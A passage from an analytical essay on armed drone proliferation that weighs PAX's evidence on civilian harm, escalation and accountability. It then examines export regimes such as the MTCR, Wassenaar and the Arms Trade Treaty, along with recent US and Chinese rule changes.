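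The Sudanese figures do compare drones with other weapons, but only by their share of the deaths. That share would rise if an army switched from artillery to drones, even if it killed no more people than before. The better evidence that drones have added to the harm in Sudan is that people are dying in places artillery could not have reached. allAfrica's *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026, Says UN* (2026) reports that Li Fung, who heads the UN human rights team for the country, said drones had extended the war beyond the front lines.

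### Do drones make force easier to choose?

Even if each drone strike kills fewer civilians than a bombing raid, governments might order so many more strikes that total civilian deaths rise. The British disarmament group Article 36 published the same argument in *Humanitarian impact of drones* (2017), whose preface says that drones make it "so much easier" to use force. *Remote Horizons* gives about US$16 million as the average price of a Reaper airframe and US$1 million to 2 million for a Wing Loong II. Using drones may also do a government little political harm. In 2015, four years after Italy first sent drones to Africa, fewer than 40 per cent of Italians knew that their country used drones in its military missions.

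The long American campaign in Yemen fits the argument best. The United States would probably not have sent pilots on hundreds of raids over a country where it was not openly at war. Northern Iraq also fits, because the PKK had sheltered for years in mountains that Turkish jets and ground troops struggled to reach.

Other cases fit less well. The Saudi-led coalition fought its air war mostly with crewed jets, so the risk to pilots didn't hold it back much. In December 2019 France finished testing its armed drones and, just two days later, used one to attack in Mali for the first time. But French forces had been fighting there since 2013, and helicopters and ground troops took part in the same operation.

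American armed drones had operated in Somalia since 2011. In 2017 the United States relaxed its rules for protecting civilians, and the number of air strikes rose. Because the drones were already there, the rule change probably contributed more to the increase than the technology did.

Kurpershoek and colleagues write that "in some cases" the use of drones by foreign states "seems to be associated" with a lower threshold for using force. The cases support this limited claim. To support a stronger one, researchers would have to compare how often governments used force before and after they got drones, ideally alongside similar governments that never got any.

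Some academics expected drones to change less than campaigners feared. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann argued that the drones of the time were too technically limited to have much effect on wars between states. They did expect significant effects on counterterrorism and on how authoritarian governments control their own people. PAX's cases fit both predictions fairly well. The Houthis shot down several Reapers and Wing Loong IIs over Yemen, and most of the governments in *Death on Delivery* were using drones against insurgents at home. But the three wrote before cheap long-range loitering munitions had spread, and their reassurance doesn't apply to those weapons.

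### Borders and precedents

Zwijnenburg and Jansen warn that cheap drones will tempt states into cross-border attacks that escalate. Such attacks have been common, but there are fewer clear cases of one leading to a bigger fight. In August 2020 a Turkish drone killed two senior Iraqi officers. Iraq protested but did not put pressure on Turkey, according to Arab News. Adam Rawnsley, a researcher who commented on a draft of *Violent Skies*, told AFP that larger powers treat Iraq as a "shooting gallery". His view implies that Iraq held back because it was weak, and that a stronger neighbour might have reacted differently.

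Drones may also help governments stop short of war. In *Unmanned Ambitions*, Zwijnenburg and Postma themselves cite research that drones allow more gradual escalation. A state that loses a drone has no dead or captured pilot to avenge, and a state attacked anonymously has no obvious target for revenge. That could explain the unclaimed attacks on radar systems and economic sites in Iraq in summer 2025. In *Drone escalation in Kurdistan* (2025), Shafaq News interprets them as a campaign to apply pressure "while avoiding confrontation".

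However, PAX says that long-range loitering munitions in Iraq and the surrounding region have often led to retaliation. Drones may both make small attacks more common and make each one less likely to start a war, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

The argument about precedent is harder to test. PAX's *How Syria became a staging ground for new drone wars* argues that campaigns of killing without a clear legal justification risk undermining the rules on lethal force outside armed conflicts. The order of events is consistent with this, since the United States began its campaign in 2002 and the UAE and Turkey later ran similar ones. But Israel was also using drones for targeted killings in Gaza, and none of the governments in PAX's cases cited American strikes to justify its own. Other states' silence may have been enough to set a precedent. Zwijnenburg and Jansen complain of the "deafening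 silence" from governments that use armed drones when they are asked for their legal reasons.

Some of these strikes have a legal basis that PAX accepts in principle. Kurpershoek and colleagues explain that a state may use force on another's territory if the host government consents, but only within the limits of that consent and subject to human rights law and the laws of war. In 2013 the president of Somalia publicly supported drone strikes against foreign fighters. By the authors' reasoning, an American strike on a Somali citizen would need further justification.

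### What armed groups gain

PAX was right that armed groups would use drones against infrastructure, and the clearest case came in Sudan, years after the Houthi attacks. Between 20 October and 4 November 2026, 29 drone strikes hit power facilities and fuel stations in 11 Sudanese states, and the UN attributes all of them to the RSF. According to the UN press release in allAfrica, the blackouts and fuel shortages affected millions of people far from the fighting and interrupted dialysis, surgery and clean water supplies. In 2020, when the Houthis' attacks had caused little physical damage, Zwijnenburg and Jansen had warned that attacks on infrastructure could cause this kind of indirect harm.

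Groups that rely on converted hobby drones have achieved much less. Islamic State's programme peaked in spring 2017 and had declined greatly by the following year, as had the group's overall power, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Islamic State and Drones* (2018). In 2021 Kurpershoek and colleagues reported that jihadist groups in West Africa were using drones for surveillance, and that governments feared armed ones would follow. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, has since used armed drones to attack military posts in Djibo, Burkina Faso, in February 2025, and carried out six more drone attacks in March. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that the explosions in northern and eastern Burkina Faso caused no casualties or damage, while an attack in Mali killed one militia member and seriously injured about a dozen others.

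The Houthis owed much of their reach to Iran. A group without a state backer can get hobby drones easily enough, but so far no such group has used them to black out a country.

### Who answers for the dead

In Somalia, a family's chance of getting an answer about an American strike could depend on its clan. Kurpershoek and colleagues note that the survivors and relatives who got the United States to reopen its investigations often came from influential clans that could attract public attention. People from weaker clans or remote areas were less likely to succeed. The Somali government was no help either, saying in 2020 that it knew of no civilian casualties from American drones.

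Governments hide the results of other air strikes too, and Kurpershoek and colleagues say the duty to account for civilian deaths is the same whatever the weapon. Drones probably make the problem worse, because governments tend to use them in places that journalists and investigators can't easily reach.

Local authorities sometimes compensate the victims' families. PKSOI describes an attack in Yemen that hit a wedding convoy of some 60 guests on its way to the bride's village. Angry residents blocked a main road and displayed the bodies. The provincial authorities then gave the families of the dead and wounded money and assault rifles, a traditional gesture of apology there.

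## What export limits does PAX ask for, and could they work?

PAX wants governments to put more drones and drone parts under export control, to refuse buyers who are likely to misuse them, and to publish the legal grounds on which they kill people with drones. It also wants UN talks on common standards. A government could tighten its licences or publish its legal position on its own. Common standards would need the main exporters to take part, and they have shown little interest. The United States has loosened its rules several times since 2017, and Portugal has postponed a planned UN resolution on armed drones.

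### The existing rules

No international agreement deals specifically with armed drones. Four sets of rules cover parts of the trade.

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and its members later added missiles that could deliver chemical and biological weapons. The rules also cover drones, armed or not. Category I includes any complete drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should normally refuse to export these drones, and they may never export a factory for making them. Category II includes other drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, whatever their payload, and governments have more discretion over exporting them. According to the MTCR's website, the rules are not legally binding, and the regime has no means of verifying compliance.

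The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists six factors that members of the US Congress should weigh before a sale. They include the buyer's missile programme and the risk that terrorists get hold of the goods, but not the buyer's record on killing civilians.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members require licences for military drones and for many of the more capable civilian ones, and they tell each other about certain sales to non-members. Each member decides for itself whether to approve a sale.

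States choose whether to join the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), but it is legally binding on those that do. PAX's programme page wrongly describes it as an example of a voluntary, non-binding regime. A party must refuse an export if it knows the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Otherwise it must assess the risk of serious violations of international law, and refuse if that risk is "overriding". The treaty covers armed drones, but Zwijnenburg and Postma point out that it does not cover many other military drones, even though these can make an army more effective.

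Since 2008, a binding Common Position on arms exports has required EU members to consider human rights, the laws of war, regional stability and the risk that weapons end up with someone else. A separate regulation on dual-use goods incorporates the MTCR and Wassenaar lists. As written, these rules come closest to what PAX wants. But national governments still issue the licences, and none of the leading sellers of armed drones is in the EU.

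In 2018, Zwijnenburg and Postma counted 94 parties to the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) and listed China as a non-member. China joined in 2020, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems* gives 116 parties.

| Exporter | MTCR | Wassenaar | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | member | member | signed, not ratified |
| China | outside, but promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines | outside | party |
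| United States | member | member | signed, but has said it will not ratify |
| Israel | outside, but follows the guidelines informally | outside | signed, not ratified |
| Russia | member | member | outside |
| Iran | outside | outside | outside |
| UAE | outside | outside | signed, not ratified |

China is therefore the only one of the seven that the ATT fully binds. Israel has informally committed to the MTCR, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* by NTI, an American non-proliferation group. The UAE told the Congressional Research Service in 2018 that it needed no policy on Category I drones because it neither made nor exported them, but press and expert reports name it as an exporter.

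Turkey, the biggest seller of MALE drones, belongs to both voluntary regimes, so getting more countries to join would not be enough.

### The 500-kilogram line

The MTCR's payload threshold explains much of Turkey's freedom to export. The payloads below are the figures usually published for each aircraft.

| Aircraft | Payload | Can it fly 300 km? | MTCR category |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | about 1,700 kg | yes | I |
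| Wing Loong II | about 480 kg of weapons, plus cameras and other equipment | yes | probably I |
| Bayraktar TB2 | about 150 kg | yes | II |

The Reaper can carry more than three times the threshold. The Wing Loong II probably exceeds it too. Its published payload is 20 kilograms below the threshold, but that figure covers only weapons, while the MTCR definition also includes mission equipment such as cameras and the extra load an aircraft could carry with less fuel. The Congressional Research Service says that press and expert reports name China as an exporter of Category I drones, without specifying the aircraft.

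The TB2 easily meets the MTCR's range threshold. It can stay up for about a day, and even at 100 kilometres an hour it would cover 2,400 kilometres in that time. Its radio link to the crew has a much shorter reach, but the MTCR defines range as the maximum distance the aircraft could fly one way. The TB2 falls outside Category I because it carries less than a third of the required weight. Long-range loitering munitions also carry too little, and most hobby drones can't fly far enough to meet the range threshold.

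A 500-kilogram threshold makes sense for an agreement about nuclear weapons but is a poor guide to the harm a drone can do to civilians. TB2s usually carry the type of munition that hit the camp at Dedebit in Tigray.

### What PAX has asked for since 2015

In his article *Drone-tocracy?*, Zwijnenburg wrote that existing agreements "lack efficacy" against the spread of military drones. PAX's *Unmanned & Uncontrolled* (2015) recommended stronger controls on drone technology and a wide debate on the use of armed unmanned systems inside and outside conflict areas. When PAX announced the report, it said Iran was already exporting drones to Syria, Sudan and Hezbollah, and that Islamic State and Hamas were using civilian drones for reconnaissance or to coordinate attacks.

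The 2016 companion study, *Emerging Unmanned Threats*, documented such civilian drones over four years in conflicts in the Middle East, North Africa and Ukraine. PAX asked for stricter export rules for commercial models. Zwijnenburg acknowledged "the difficulties that naturally come with controlling dual-use exports". He said states and producers should look at options for keeping the technology from unwanted users, but did not say which options.

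The Dutch government largely agreed with PAX about the problem. In an October 2016 letter to parliament, ministers said they had consulted academics, campaigners and companies that July. Participants concluded that many export rules already existed but could barely keep up with the technology and the growing supply of drones and components. One idea was to require licences for people who buy or own drones in the Netherlands. The ministers replied that this was not simply a national decision and that talks were under way in the EU.

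In 2018, Zwijnenburg and Postma made more specific recommendations. They said states should update their control lists and, before selling a drone, consider how the buyer might misuse it given the security situation in the buyer's region, and whether it could end up with somebody else. They also wanted a global platform for discussing new military uses of drones, and a "normative and/or regulatory framework" for their use and export. That phrase leaves open whether the rules should be binding. PAX has criticised voluntary commitments ever since, but it usually asks for "standards", which needn't take the form of a treaty.

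The organisation later asked more of the states that carry out strikes. Muñoz, Pol and Zwijnenburg, in *Informal roundtable meeting on military drones in Africa*, set out recommendations after a meeting in Geneva that took place some time after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine:

- States that use armed drones should publish their rules and procedures. For counter-terrorism strikes, they should explain the legal and factual grounds case by case and say who died.
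- They should investigate every allegation of unlawful death and publish the results. Victims should be able to go to court and obtain reparation.
- Other states should not supply data or logistical support for unlawful strikes.
- Exporting states should use the same drone categories in every control regime and apply clear criteria to prevent irresponsible sales.

The demands for disclosure are the easiest to meet. A government can publish its legal position whatever its competitors do, and outsiders can easily check whether it has. Disclosure wouldn't stop a government from carrying out strikes on grounds that others reject, but it would give courts and parliaments a stated position to challenge.

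PAX overstates the gap in export controls on dual-use goods. It says on its programme page that existing controls do not cover weaponised commercial drones or military drones made with commercial parts. But MTCR Category II includes dual-use components, and the Wassenaar list includes many civilian drones that can fly beyond their operator's sight. The controls do leave out simple hobby drones and ordinary parts.

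### The Joint Declaration and the UN

In October 2016 the United States and 53 other states issued a Joint Declaration on exporting and using armed drones. Its five principles covered international law, openness about exports, and standards for use. The Dutch ministers who replied to PAX that month had helped to prepare the declaration as part of a small group, and the Netherlands had organised one of the first meetings.

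Zwijnenburg and Postma report that civil society groups complained that the commitments were voluntary, that the language was ambiguous and full of loopholes, and that the groups had no part in the negotiations. Even participating governments had little chance to change the text they were given. Some of the same objections appear in Rights and Security International's *Joint civil society statement on US-led drone export initiative*, which campaigners published while the American-led group was drafting more detailed standards.

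The declaration attracted some countries outside the export regimes, as the Dutch ministers told parliament. Its African supporters included Nigeria and Mali, which both later killed civilians in drone strikes. That supports PAX's complaint that signing up required too little.

The detailed standards were never produced. Zwijnenburg and Postma had seen no progress by August 2018, and Muñoz and colleagues wrote that the process had stalled under the Trump administration, with no known updates. An expert at their Geneva meeting recommended reviving the declaration, but PAX did not include this in its recommendations.

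PAX preferred a UN process. According to Zwijnenburg and Postma, UNIDIR's 2017 paper *Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* had proposed a UN General Assembly resolution with a mandate to develop standards. This would involve every state concerned, including those that had no say in the American text.

PAX has since pressed for such talks at the General Assembly's disarmament committee. PAX's *In the crosshairs?* (2023) summarises a meeting there in October 2023, at which Zwijnenburg called for a multilateral process and said states should clarify their legal position on using armed drones, including outside armed conflict. The Dutch disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, said agreement was difficult because drones vary widely and have become instruments of geopolitical power. Portugal offered to help organise discussions.

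Portugal led a joint statement on armed drones in 2024 and planned to follow it with a resolution. It has postponed the resolution, according to PAX's *Why drones need to be part of the UN disarmament debate*. In October 2025, Roos Boer of PAX addressed the committee for 19 organisations. In her speech, PAX's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (2025), she described "a dangerous global arms race with no guardrails".

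There has been a little more movement under the ATT, but only in discussions that have not yet produced new limits. Control Arms, a coalition that campaigns on the treaty, asked its members in 2025 to dedicate discussions to weapon parts and components. The treaty's working groups took up the subject in 2026, according to Control Arms' *Activity Report 2025* (2026). At the treaty's conference that August, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2026) drew attention to criminals' use of drones and cited a Brazilian gang that had dropped explosives on police.

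### American and Chinese rules

The United States has moved away from PAX's position since 2015. That year the Obama administration required buyers of American drones to promise to use them in accordance with international law. From 2017 the Trump administration asked the other MTCR members to relax the rules for some drones. In July 2020 it acted alone and began to treat selected Category I drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Predator, the Reaper and the much larger Global Hawk among the affected drones. The Biden administration kept the policy.

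In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter jet exports. It still considers each sale separately, but without the MTCR's presumption that it should refuse. The change made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers, according to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025).

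In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also loosened the rules for civilian drones. Its *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) removed the licence requirement for exporting drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members. The bureau expected only 30 fewer licence applications a year.

A broader rule in August allowed companies to export many drones with less than three hours' endurance to most countries without a licence, according to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini. But the rule is stricter about military buyers. Sellers have to check for them in any deal involving China, Iraq, Venezuela or three other countries, and the government now treats a wider range of drones as military.

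China also uses three hours as a dividing line. In *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, Chen (2026) reports for the state newspaper Global Times that since 18 November 2026, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for drones that can fly beyond their operator's sight and stay up for three hours or longer. Some drones with shorter endurance need an export certificate, which exporters get through a simpler procedure. The controls also cover autopilots and certain engines made specially for drones.

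China's export controls matter because it leads the production of civilian drones. It is controlling parts as well as whole aircraft, as PAX has long wanted governments to do. But we can't tell from a licence requirement how many sales officials will refuse, or whether they will consider what the buyer does to civilians. The Chinese commerce ministry says it will approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026).

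### Would somebody else make the sale?

Supporters of looser American rules argue that restraint mostly helps competitors. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that an American official said the 2025 policy would make the United States the leading supplier of drones instead of leaving the market to its Turkish and Chinese rivals. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that sending more capable American drones and missiles to selected partners would help solve today's security problems.

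Buyers do go elsewhere, as Saudi Arabia and the UAE did when they turned to China. But Saudi Arabia already owned armed Chinese drones when it asked for more than 100 Reapers, so the American sale could well enlarge its fleet rather than simply replace a Chinese sale.

PAX responded to the competition argument when it published *Violent Skies* in 2020, complaining in a press statement carried by ReliefWeb that states were undermining export agreements because they feared competition. That description is fair, but it doesn't give an individual exporter a reason to hold back. Common rules would, and the MTCR already has a modest version. If one member reports that it has refused a sale, the others should consult it before they make the same sale. The arrangement doesn't bind China or Israel, and it doesn't apply to drones that no member refuses to sell.

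Critics also say the MTCR is the wrong tool. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* calls it "gravely out of date" for many drones, because they meet the weight and distance test without posing the nuclear threat the MTCR was meant to prevent. The Congressional Research Service notes that two RAND reports played down the danger that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. But it also cites Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, who warned that relaxing the rules for drones could later justify relaxing them for missiles.

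The critics are probably right about the nuclear threat. But PAX is concerned with conventional strikes, and the presumption of refusal was a useful restraint on those, even if it was meant for another purpose.

### Are the parts too common to control?

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its January rule partly by citing the wide availability of similar drones from foreign suppliers. If a customer can buy the same product in many countries, a licence requirement in one of them achieves little.

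Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, found that armed groups get their drones and components mainly from commercial sources, and presented this research at the UN meeting in 2023. This is why PAX wants controls on those sources, but the controls would have to reach many sellers. Muñoz and colleagues report that even the Houthis' long-range weapons contain commercially available parts.

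Export controls are more likely to work on specialised parts than on ordinary ones. Relatively few companies make drone autopilots, which have few other uses, whereas millions of people have legitimate reasons to buy a small camera. Checks on buyers might catch some suspicious orders for ordinary parts, but a determined group could split its purchases between shops and countries.

### Ukraine

A state under attack may need drones quickly, and Ukraine is the clearest case. Most American military drone exports in recent years went there, while most of Iran's went to Russia (Udinmwen, 2026). A general refusal to sell would have hurt Ukraine more than Russia, which had its own industry and a willing supplier in Iran.

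Zwijnenburg and Postma accept that states have "legitimate security needs", and PAX doesn't ask governments to refuse all exports. A case-by-case assessment could approve a sale to Ukraine and refuse one to Russia. But their recommendations don't explain how to weigh self-defence against the danger of escalation, and almost any weapon sent to a war zone could increase that danger. An expert at the Geneva meeting worried that governments had suddenly abandoned long-standing export principles to arm Ukraine.

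Ukraine is now preparing to export arms itself. In July 2026, its National Security and Defense Council presented an export mechanism to the country's arms makers, according to the council's *Drone Deal*. The end of the war could leave a large industry looking for foreign customers, and its choice of customers will test the risk assessments PAX wants.

### Who would have to agree?

Zwijnenburg and Postma want to update the control lists of the existing regimes, but the MTCR makes every decision by consensus. Turkey, Russia and the United States would all have to agree to a payload threshold low enough to put the TB2 in Category I, and the United States has spent years asking for looser rules.

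A General Assembly resolution would be easier to pass, since it needs only a majority and no state has a veto. It could start talks on standards, but it could not oblige Turkey or Iran to follow them. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every state. It bars states from helping armed groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires export controls on those weapons and the means of delivering them, including drones that could do so. But it doesn't cover drones for conventional strikes, which are PAX's concern.

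African participants would also have to be convinced. Speakers at the Geneva meeting objected to double standards for Western and African states in debates about who may own armed drones. One recommendation there was that Nigeria make its own drones instead of importing them, which would put the finished aircraft outside foreign export controls. PAX's demands for published rules, investigations and compensation are less open to the charge of double standards, because they apply equally to the United States, France and Nigeria.
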